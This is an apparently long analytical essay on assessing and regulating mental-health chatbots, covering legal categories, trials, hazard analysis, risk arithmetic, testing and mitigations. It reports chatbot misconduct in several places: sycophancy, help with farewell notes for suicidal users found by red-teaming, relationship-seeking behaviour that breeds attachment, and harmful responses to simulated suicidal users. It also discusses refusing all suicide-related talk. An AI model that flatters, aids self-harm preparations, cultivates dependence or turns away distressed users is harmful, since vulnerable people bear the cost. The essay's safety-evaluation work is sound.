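All three versions could run on the same model and give a user in crisis the same answer. Whether the FDA regulates a product depends much more on the maker's claims than on the danger. The distinction has a reason, since the FDA can't examine every relaxation app, and a person who buys a treatment for depression is more likely to be ill and to rely on it in place of a doctor. But people with depression also use everyday companion apps, despite the disclaimers.

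The low-risk condition could correct for this. A product fails that condition if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA gives sunlamps, lasers and brain stimulation as examples. A chatbot that might encourage a suicidal user arguably belongs with them, but the FDA has left that open. If it agreed, the companion and the habit coach would lose their wellness status whatever their advertising claimed.

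A chatbot's answers could also disqualify it as a wellness product. The FDA excludes products from that category if their interface or functions include treatment guidance or references to specific diseases. The exclusion appears in a discussion of sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, so it may not apply to conversation. If it does, the everyday companion could be disqualified by a single answer advising someone to halve a dose of antidepressants.

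Some safety features create a similar problem because they can turn a wellness product into a medical device. A wellness product may suggest that a user see a health professional, but the notification can't name a condition, use a clinical threshold or form part of continuous monitoring of a disease. Adding regular depression screening to a companion might therefore protect users better but also make the companion a medical device. In the EU, by contrast, a companion outside medical-device law would still have to meet the general product-safety rules.

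### What trials have found

Trials give a company evidence about which harms and benefits are real and how large they are. So far, they suggest that chatbots designed to provide therapy can reduce symptoms of depression over several weeks. Trials of general-purpose chatbots have found little lasting benefit to wellbeing and some signs of users' growing attachment to the chatbot.

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot is the 2025 study of Therabot, a generative chatbot that Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth trained on expert-written dialogues. They recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an academic appraisal, reports the results on the PHQ-9, a depression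 questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5 points. After eight weeks, the difference was 3.7 points.

The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.84 for anxiety after four weeks and 0.82 for concerns about weight. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The confidence intervals were wide, however, and the true effect on anxiety could plausibly lie between 0.38 and 1.30.

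The trial's design probably makes the chatbot look more effective than it is. Participants knew whether they had received it, and comparison with a waiting list can only show that Therabot is better than waiting. About 27% of participants were already in some form of treatment. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with clinical supervision, and a company that releases a similar chatbot without that supervision can't assume the same results.

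Reviews that pool many trials find smaller effects. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies of 1,301 people and found an effect of 0.40 on depression. Across eight studies of 1,161 people, it found practically no effect on anxiety (0.03). *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found an effect of 0.43 on depression, but results varied widely across the 17 comparisons. The most reliable benefit came from chatbots that choose their replies from a stored set. The result for generative chatbots alone wasn't statistically significant, so a company can't use the pooled figure to support a generative product.

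General-purpose chatbots have done less well. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Three-quarters of those who discussed a problem later reported following the advice. Immediately after the conversation, the group that discussed problems had slightly lower wellbeing than the control group (by 0.09 on a combined score), but two to three weeks later there was no detectable difference.

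This doesn't contradict the Therabot result. Heinz and colleagues studied people with clinical symptoms over several weeks and compared them with people on a waiting list, whereas Luettgau and colleagues studied the general population after one conversation and compared advice with a pleasant chat. Neither design can show how months of unsupervised use affect someone with depression, which is what the maker of a low-mood chatbot most needs to know.

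OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied longer use in a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. After adjusting for time spent, they found that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users (regression coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04) and less emotionally dependent (−0.07 and −0.11). These advantages faded with heavier use.

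People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier (0.03), more dependent on it (0.10) and less sociable with other people (−0.05), and this result drew the most concern. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so longer conversations may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked for longer. All participants had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

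In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of this problem by randomly assigning a suspected cause of attachment. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation.

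In the four-week trial, the warmer versions made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended than the colder versions did. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. People increasingly wanted to continue the relationship even as they enjoyed it less, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so a company can't avoid the problem just by ruling out extreme behaviour.

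It's debatable whether attachment is itself a harm. People are also sad to part from friends, and we don't usually call that an injury. Kirk and colleagues found a reason for concern, which was that participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on. A cautious company would treat attachment as a warning sign and check for clearer harms, such as lost sleep or less contact with other people.

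Evidence from studies longer than a few weeks is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with people accounted for the link. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but they couldn't randomise who used the service. A bereavement, for example, could both lead someone to use a companion app and lower their wellbeing.

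A chatbot's design can also benefit wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, among students at several American institutions. Loneliness fell faster among students with the app than in the control group, and their positive feelings held up better. The app had no measurable effect on negative feelings.

### Is wellbeing too vague to regulate?

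One objection to a duty to protect wellbeing is that wellbeing can't be measured the way a manufacturer measures the length of a kettle cord. People disagree about what makes a life go well, so two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. On this view, the duty leaves companies guessing and gives officials too much discretion. The objection is strong against the WHO definition, which would make almost any disappointing product unsafe.

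It applies less strongly to specific outcomes that researchers already measure with validated scales, which are questionnaires whose scores they have checked against other evidence, such as clinical diagnoses. Luettgau and colleagues combined answers from ten of these scales, including measures of depression, anxiety, life satisfaction and mood, into one wellbeing score. They also looked for harm to individuals, which an average can hide. On the PHQ-2, a two-question depression screen scored from 0 to 6, a score of 3 or more suggests possible depression. They counted how many people crossed that threshold and how many got worse by at least 2 points, and did the same with a similar screen for anxiety.

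About 6% to 8% of people got worse on these measures in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. Many of them would presumably have got worse without a chatbot. A company that surveyed only its own users might blame its product for all of these declines, or dismiss a real increase in them as normal. Companies can use scales to measure wellbeing, but they need a comparison group before they can attribute a change to their product.

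Whether a system appears harmful can also depend on the scale used. Flourish appears to help on a scale of positive feelings but not on a scale of negative ones. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot. The plan should therefore name its scales, like its other criteria, before testing starts. Gasiola and colleagues warn more broadly of "risk hacking", in which providers who choose how to calculate risk can make a system look safer than it is and avoid stricter rules. They add that the EU has not yet presented a specific method for the calculation. Vague law makes risk hacking easier, and a regulator could limit it by naming the outcomes and scales in advance.

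Even with good scales, small effects are hard to detect. If 7% of people get worse without a chatbot and 8% get worse with one, that is 1,000 additional people among 100,000 users. A trial would need about 11,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, several times more than any of these trials had. A trial that found no harm may therefore have been too small to detect it.

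The maker of the low-mood chatbot could still write a usable definition of harm in its plan. For example, it could count a user as harmed if their PHQ-2 score rises by at least 2 points within four weeks and reaches 3 or more, and compare the rate with that of similar people who don't use the chatbot. The two PHQ-2 questions don't cover suicidal thoughts, so the plan would need separate measures for those and for sleep, dependence and time spent with other people.

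## How are risks found and measured before release?

A company can only estimate a risk that somebody has thought of, so teams first search for hazards. They usually combine several methods because each one misses hazards that another finds. They then estimate how often each hazard will lead to harm. For a chatbot, some of these estimates can come from thousands of tests, but others are little better than guesses.

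### Finding the hazards

The simplest method is a list of questions about use and misuse. The team behind the low-mood chatbot might ask who besides the intended adults will use it, what happens when a user is drunk, and what users will stop doing once they have it. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, following the AI Act, includes interaction with other AI systems in its definition of foreseeable misuse. For example, a phone assistant might shorten the chatbot's reply when reading it aloud and leave out the crisis number.

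Failure mode analysis is more systematic. Engineers list the steps a system must perform, ask how each could fail, and trace the causes and effects. For the chatbot, the team could start with the steps between a user's message about suicide and a conversation with a trained person. The table shows an invented example.

| Step | How it could fail | Possible cause | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
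| Recognise the crisis | The chatbot treats a goodbye as small talk | The user hints instead of stating a plan | No crisis help appears |
| Show emergency contacts | The number is for another country | The chatbot has the wrong location | The call doesn't connect |
| Connect a call to a trained person | Nobody answers | Too few staff work at night | The user gives up |
| Continue the conversation safely | The chatbot shows the contacts, then helps to write a farewell note | It treats the note as an ordinary writing task | The user gets help with preparations |

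Many companies then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. This can put a common annoyance ahead of a rare failure that could kill someone. For example, the annoyance might score 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 and the deadly failure 10 × 2 × 3 = 60.

Failure mode analysis also misses harms that occur when nothing breaks. A user might rely on the chatbot for months and put off seeing a doctor, even though every reply was good. To find such hazards, analysts have to examine the whole system, including its users and the organisations around them. In one such method, STPA, they map who controls what, then ask what happens if each action is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or too short. For example, if the chatbot showed emergency contacts after every sad message, users might learn to ignore them.

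*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), from the British government's Government Communications, covers the use of AI at work. Because there were few past cases to learn from, its developers wrote short scenarios about ordinary decisions to identify risks. In one, a manager uses AI to score job applications and accepts every score because the explanations sound plausible. Her employer requires managers to check the scores but has made the training optional. Testing the software alone wouldn't reveal this problem.

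Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Clinicians might pose as users who hide their distress, or other AI models might play the users. Transluce, a non-profit research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Newer models were much less likely to encourage suicide openly, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when they should have detected the user's distress. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the testers choose the conversations most likely to cause it.

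Past incidents can reveal hazards that a team would not otherwise imagine. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her case gives a team reason to question any assumption that users with a therapist are safer. The team should add the hazard that a user confides only in the chatbot, and ask whether a list of phone numbers is enough for someone who is hiding her thoughts from a professional.

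### Hazards typical of machine learning

Some hazards arise because a system learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. The main early guidance on these hazards for medical devices was AAMI's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), known as TIR34971. According to TechNation, it mainly covers data management, bias, data security and privacy, overtrust, and systems that adapt. The guidance keeps the usual risk management process but covers additional ways a product can fail.

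BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* explains that the standard's developers wanted it to become the basis for international guidance. ISO published that guidance in June 2026 as ISO/TS 24971-2. The table illustrates six hazards from these documents with invented examples.

| Hazard | How it arises | X-ray software | Low-mood chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Training examples are wrong or unrepresentative | Doctors labelled some tumours as normal | The examples include few older people |
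| Overfitting | The model learns details that don't apply to new cases | It recognises one hospital's scanner instead of tumours | It recognises only the crisis phrases in its training data |
| Bias | The model treats groups differently | It misses more tumours in younger patients | It misses more crises in a second language |
| Overtrust | People rely on the system more than they should | A radiologist stops checking "normal" scans | A user follows its advice on medicines |
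| Drift | Conditions change after training | The hospital buys a new scanner | Users adopt new slang |
| Retraining or continuous learning | The model changes after the tests | An update misses more rare tumours | An update makes the replies more flattering |

The chatbot column goes beyond the ISO document, which excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and consulting organisation, calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models fit the document's own definition of machine learning. It also finds that the guidance identifies risks but rarely explains how to measure them. The chatbot's maker can start from the document's list but has to add hazards specific to language models.

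One of these hazards is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a test in which the company gave its late-2025 models a broad set of older conversations where an earlier model may have been sycophantic. The new models changed course appropriately in only 10% to 37% of them. The highest score came from the model Anthropic had trained to push back most, and some users found its pushback excessive. A team that adds sycophancy to its list should therefore also add the opposite hazard, that a blunt reply drives a distressed user away.

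### From a hazard to a number

Risk managers use the same multiplication as in the kettle example. They call the probability of the hazardous situation P1 and the probability that it leads to harm P2:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

One hazardous situation for the low-mood chatbot is that a user expresses suicidal intent and the chatbot fails to offer crisis help. The harm is a death to which that failure contributes. All the figures in this estimate are invented.

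| Step | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 users × 50 | 5,000,000 |
| Conversations with suicidal intent | 0.1% of 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures to offer crisis help | 2% of 5,000 | 100 |
| Deaths to which a failure contributes | 1% of 100 | 1 |

P1 is 0.1% × 2%, or 1 in 50,000 conversations, and P2 is 1%, so the probability of a death is 1 in 5 million per conversation. This amounts to one expected death a year among 100,000 users.

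The yearly figure matters because a harm that is very unlikely in any single interaction can still be likely to happen to somebody during a year, as Gasiola and colleagues point out.

One expected death a year is an average. If deaths occur independently at that rate, the chance of a year without any is about 37%. A first year with no deaths would therefore be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

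P2 is the least certain figure in the calculation. The company can count conversations and test how often the chatbot fails, but to measure P2 it would have to know which deaths crisis help would have prevented. It may never hear about a death, and investigators may not know the person used a chatbot. A trial that withheld crisis help from some users would be unethical. Clinicians would therefore have to choose a plausible value, and the result changes in direct proportion to it.

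| P2 | Expected deaths per year | Risk per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1, or one every ten years | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The failure rate is much less uncertain. If the chatbot failed in 30 of 1,500 independent tests, the measured rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 2.8%. Across that interval, the estimated number of deaths ranges only from 0.7 to 1.4, provided that the tests resemble real conversations.

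### How many users are in crisis?

The best-known public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages.

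These rates can't be used directly in the example, which uses the share of conversations over a year. A weekly rate of 0.15% of users could mean a yearly rate anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people were in crisis every week, to 7.8% (0.15% × 52), if different people were in crisis each week. People who choose a chatbot for low mood are also more likely to be in crisis than people who use ChatGPT to write emails.

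Rare events are hard to count even with a good detector. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve suicidal intent. A detector that finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 999 conversations that don't involve suicidal intent. Only about 9% of its flags will be right, and a company that counted every flag as a real case would report a rate of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. OpenAI describes the same problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

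*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The conversations took place in September and December 2025 and were used with the users' consent. An AI judge checked them for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the published failure rates imply that it flagged about 790, or 4%. Some of these flags were probably false alarms, and others concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. But if only a tenth of the flagged conversations involved suicidal intent, the rate would be 0.4%, which would raise the estimate for the low-mood chatbot from one death a year to four.

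Companies don't yet report such figures in a standard way. In August 2026, a study of mental health discussions in public AI conversations called for standardised reporting so that regulators could compare chatbots and track changes over time, according to epocrates (2026).

Other rare hazards besides suicide also need to be counted. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, the low-mood chatbot would have about 3,800 such conversations a year, compared with the 5,000 with suicidal intent.

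### Setting a threshold and proving that the system meets it

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is what the provider measures, and a threshold is the limit. The threshold has to be probabilistic because an AI system can answer the same message well once and badly the next time, so passing a test once is weak evidence that the system will pass it again.

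For the chatbot, the metric could be the share of conversations with suicidal intent in which its next reply lacks a working local crisis contact. The threshold could be 0.2%, a tenth of the starting estimate, met with 95% confidence in every age group. The Act doesn't specify a threshold or a confidence level.

Meeting such a threshold doesn't by itself make the risk acceptable, because the number of deaths also depends on how many people use the chatbot. The final draft of ISO's machine-learning guidance distinguishes acceptance criteria for a device's performance from criteria for acceptable risk.

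The confidence level matters because a company can avoid finding failures by running very few tests. Gasiola and colleagues warn that treating an unobserved harm as having zero probability rewards companies for collecting less data. The rule of three corrects for this. If a system has no failures in n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule comes from the chance of passing n tests in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p, the answer is p ≈ 3/n.

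The company therefore needs 1,500 tests without a failure to show that the chatbot fails in fewer than 0.2% of cases. If one test fails, it needs about 2,400 in total. If the plan applies the limit separately to four age groups, the company needs at least 1,500 tests for each group, or 6,000 in total. Ten tests without a failure would show very little, because a system that fails a quarter of the time still has more than a 5% chance of passing all ten.

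The rule of three also requires the tests to be independent. Stamatis and colleagues asked each of several models 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to the six highest-risk questions in 13.67% of runs, but almost all of these came from one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. Repeating a question 100 times shows how reliably a model handles that question, but not how it would handle 100 different ones, so 1,500 runs of 30 questions don't satisfy the rule.

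Choosing the metric also involves a trade-off. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A failure rate of 0.2% is hard to measure when experts disagree on roughly a quarter of the replies. "Shows a working crisis contact" is much easier to judge, but a reply that gives a helpline number and then helps with a farewell note would pass. The company therefore needs a second metric for harmful assistance, especially since Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply.

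### Why test conversations may not resemble real ones

A failure rate depends heavily on which conversations the testers choose. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on suicide and self-harm in three ways. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, in 86% of longer conversations, and in 91% of real conversations that an older model had begun and sometimes handled badly. Using the corresponding failure rates in the low-mood example would give estimates of 0.7, 7 and 4.5 deaths a year.

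None of these figures necessarily fits the example. "Appropriate" covers more than offering crisis help, and testers often select hard cases. OpenAI says its test conversations are so challenging that the error rates don't represent average use. Multiplying a failure rate from hard cases by the total number of crisis conversations would therefore overstate the risk. A test made up of short, explicit messages could understate it.

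In the Ash study, the system appeared much less safe in a test than in real conversations, though the comparison exaggerates the gap. Ash gave direct answers 11% of the time in the 30-question test, but that figure includes answers to questions that clinicians had rated low-risk. For the highest-risk questions, it was 0.17%. The test also left out a separate safety classifier that protects real users. From the 20,000 real conversations, clinicians reviewed the flagged cases that the safety system had missed. They found no user at risk of suicide who had gone without crisis resources, but they did find three cases of self-harm without suicidal intent in which the system had failed to offer help.

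The real-world result may also be too favourable. Clinicians saw only conversations that the AI judge had flagged, so they couldn't find a crisis that both the judge and the safety system missed. The study therefore calls its failure rate a lower bound. Even if all 790 flagged conversations had involved suicide risk, finding no failures among them would only show that the failure rate was below about 0.4%. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash.

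Companies often test chatbots with simulated users because waiting for real crises is slow and dangerous. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe one such test, VERA-MH, which simulates conversations about suicide, evaluates the chatbot's replies and then rates the chatbot. The result depends partly on how realistic the simulated users are, since one who explains a crisis in tidy paragraphs is probably easier to help than a real person who types only a few words. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) identifies eight ways to compare simulated users with real people, including their emotions, the personal details they reveal, the length of their messages and their spelling mistakes.

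According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic tested six major models with 300 role plays by licensed clinicians. The models generally handled suicide risk better when it was explicit than when it was hinted at or unclear.

Developers can make simulations more realistic, but it is difficult to check how realistic they are. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves, to improve its simulated users. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots with adolescents, four clinicians compared two simulators across ten conversations without knowing which simulator had produced each one. Such a comparison can show which simulator sounds more like a teenager, but not whether either behaves like a teenager in crisis.

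### When nobody can estimate the probability

When a company can't estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use that list to judge and reduce the risk. Medical-device engineers often assume the worst case by setting the unknown probability to 1, then concentrate on the parts of the risk they can control. For the chatbot, setting P2 to 1 would mean treating all 100 failures a year as potential deaths. This doesn't predict 100 deaths, but it stops the company from dismissing the failures because P2 is probably small.

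Where some evidence exists, a company can use a cautious value instead. Gasiola and colleagues suggest the upper confidence bound as one way to avoid underestimating a risk. With a failure rate of 2.8% instead of 2%, the low-mood chatbot would fail 140 times a year. If clinicians thought that P2 could plausibly reach 5%, the cautious estimate would be seven deaths a year. The risk management file should record that figure beside the central estimate of one death, along with who chose the value of P2 and why.

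## Which mitigations count, and in what order?

Safety rules rank mitigations because some work whatever people do, while others work only if somebody reads and follows an instruction. The maker first tries to design the hazard out, then adds protective measures against what is left, and finally informs and trains users. ISO gives the example of a syringe meant for one patient, which becomes dangerous if a nurse uses it on a second. The safest option is a syringe that destroys itself after the first injection, the next best is one that clearly shows it has been used, and the weakest is a printed warning against reuse.

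The first option isn't always available. X-ray machines always scatter some radiation, so hospitals have to protect their staff with lead shields and aprons.

### What the law says about the order

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to prioritize safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, then safety information and training.

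Article 9(5) of the AI Act has the same three items without those words. In the European Commission's current text, the provider must (a) eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", (b) where appropriate, apply control measures for risks that it can't eliminate, and (c) give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, concludes that Article 9 sets no priority and that the coming European standard will supply one. CEN-CENELEC's draft of that standard has a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control".

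VDE is right about the wording of the law, but the difference may matter little. Point (b) makes sense only after a provider has tried point (a), so a provider that went straight to warnings would struggle to show that it had complied. A bigger difference is that point (c) refers to deployers, and the low-mood chatbot has no deployer between its maker and a person using it at home. Device law refers to users, which fits the chatbot better.

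Warnings come last because they work only if the user sees them, understands them, remembers them at the right moment and is able to act on them. If, for illustration, each step succeeds 80% of the time, the warning works about 41% of the time. The success rate is probably lower for someone in a suicidal crisis.

Warnings can also conflict. In an example from ISO, staff must never leave an unconscious patient unattended but must also stand behind a screen while taking an X-ray, so they can't follow both instructions.

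### Can a warning count at all?

For years, European medical-device experts disagreed about whether manufacturers could claim that information for users reduced risk. An annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 stated that manufacturers "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction" to such information. The argument was that the device directive of the time required manufacturers to inform users about the risks that remained after control measures, so this information could not itself count as a control measure.

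That argument treats instructions for avoiding a hazard and disclosures of residual risk as the same kind of information. "Do not reuse this syringe" tells a nurse how to avoid a hazard, while "About 2% of patients get a urinary infection after this treatment" describes a risk that the patient can only accept or refuse. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) drew this distinction and would let a manufacturer count instructions as a mitigation, but never the disclosure of a residual risk. The Commission didn't accept the paper, and the working group that wrote it included employees of device makers, such as Philips and Roche, that stood to gain from the looser reading.

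The 2017 Regulation largely settled the matter in the group's favour. It lists safety information among the control measures and puts the duty to disclose residual risks in a separate sentence. In BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a questioner said BSI had consistently denied that user information reduces risk. BSI replied that instructions may reduce risk, but that manufacturers should claim this cautiously, justify it, and not rely on instructions alone. Van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, finds no remaining conflict between the standard and EU device law. He works for Philips and sat on the 2014 working group.

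A company that wants to count a notice as a mitigation should show, in a test with real users, that people follow it.

### The chatbot, step by step

The low-mood chatbot initially failed to offer crisis help in 100 of 5,000 conversations with suicidal intent, with one expected death a year. The table shows how three measures might change these numbers. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Measure | Failures left per year | Failure rate | Expected deaths per year |
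|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 100 | 2% | 1 |
| Design | Narrower purpose: no stories, role play or letters | 60 | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| Protection | Crisis detector with handover to a person | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Information | Notice to users | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Suppose the testers found that 40 of the 100 failures happened when the user presented the crisis as a request for a story, a poem or a farewell letter. The company removes the functions for writing these. Anyone who asks for one now gets a fixed reply with local crisis contacts, and those 40 failures disappear.

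The detector is a separate program that reads every message. When it finds signs of a crisis, it shows the contacts and offers a call with a trained person. The company assumes that it will catch 50 of the remaining 60 failures, or 83%. This rate should be lower than the 97% or so that a good detector can catch in a test, which would mean 58 of the 60. The chatbot has already missed the crisis in these conversations, and the detector may well miss the same signs.

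The notice discloses a residual risk (the chatbot can miss a crisis) and gives users an instruction (a number to call). The company still has to write the notice, but claims no risk reduction from it because it hasn't shown that people in crisis call the number.

Deaths fall in proportion to failures only if the 10 remaining failures are no more dangerous, on average, than the original 100. They could well be more dangerous, because the people who hide their intentions best may be among those at greatest risk. If 3% of the remaining failures, rather than 1%, contributed to a death, the estimate would be 0.3 deaths a year.

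A company can also make any measure look powerful by comparing the product with a dangerous version it never meant to sell. If a measure is always part of the design, van Vroonhoven advises estimating the risk only with it in place. A "tenfold reduction" therefore matters less than the 0.2%, and the company can claim that figure only after running the required number of tests on the finished chatbot.

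### In place, and working

The plan sets out how to check that each mitigation, including information for users, is in place and effective. The company must also look for new risks that the mitigation creates.

| Measure | Is it in place? | Does it work? | What new risk might it create? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower purpose | Engineers request stories and letters in every new version | Testers hide crises in other kinds of request | People the chatbot turns away go to a less safe one |
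| Detector and handover | Engineers send test messages and place calls at 3 a.m. | Clinicians count missed crises and unanswered calls | False alarms fill the line or drive users away |
| Notice | Someone checks that it appears, with the right local number | Researchers see whether users remember it and would call | Users stop reading notices |

A good score on a general medical test can't replace the second check. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that less than 0.7% of the questions in the standard tests of health AI were about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Only nine of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts came from tests built around conversation. Purpose-built tests exist, such as VERA-MH. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a validation study of VERA-MH with human raters.

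Small tests of detectors prove little. *Copewell* (2026) reports that a wellness chatbot's detector caught 30 out of 30 crises, but a detector that misses almost one crisis in ten could get the same result. The test also included fewer than 30 real crises, because some of the 30 scenarios were frustrated exaggerations. The detector tended to flag such exaggerations, although it should not have.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a larger test, on roughly 900 texts. The filter caught 96.7% of the suicide cases, missing four, and raised 17 false alarms. It was weaker on eating disorders, where it caught 91.7% of cases and missed ten.

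Those 17 false alarms were 2.2% of the texts that didn't involve suicide. The low-mood chatbot has almost 5 million such conversations a year, so at the same rate its detector would raise about 300 false alarms a day alongside 13 real ones. If only a tenth of the people behind the false alarms accepted the call, they would outnumber everyone in crisis by two to one. A company that staffed the line for 13 calls a day would leave suicidal users waiting behind people who had written that their job was killing them. The company could make the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more crises.

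A safeguard can do harm even when it correctly detects danger. In one test scenario in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a 21-year-old writing at two in the morning wants someone to take the danger seriously without panicking and pushing him away, and he will reject anything that sounds scripted. A reply that moves quickly to a hotline number could confirm his fear of being pushed away. The scenario is fictional, so it can't show how often this happens, but a company that counts only how often hotline numbers are displayed would record the reply as a success. The clinicians' criteria in *SAFE-Teen* go further and include whether the chatbot helps a teenager identify someone who could realistically help.

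The side effect of narrowing the purpose is the hardest to see. If the company went further and had the chatbot refuse every conversation that mentions suicide, its failure rate might fall to almost nothing while the people it refused turned to another chatbot or to nobody. The risk management file would look better even if more people died. The company should therefore also test how often the chatbot turns away sad users who only want to talk, and set a limit for that before it sees the results.

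### Recognising a crisis is only half of it

The most detailed recent comparison of crisis safeguards comes from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with public versions of Character.AI, Replika and four general-purpose chatbots. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were explicitly planning suicide. A second model then checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour, such as encouraging the plan or taking the place of professional care.

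How often a chatbot recognised a crisis was a poor guide to how safely it responded. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 88%, but Grok showed five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 82.5% of its conversations, compared with 10% for Claude. The companion apps did badly on both measures, fully recognising the crisis in 44% to 58% of conversations and showing at least five instances of harmful behaviour in more than three-quarters. They often listened without judging, but their crisis referral rate was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. Even Claude, the safest product in the study, behaved harmfully at least once in 46.7% of its conversations.

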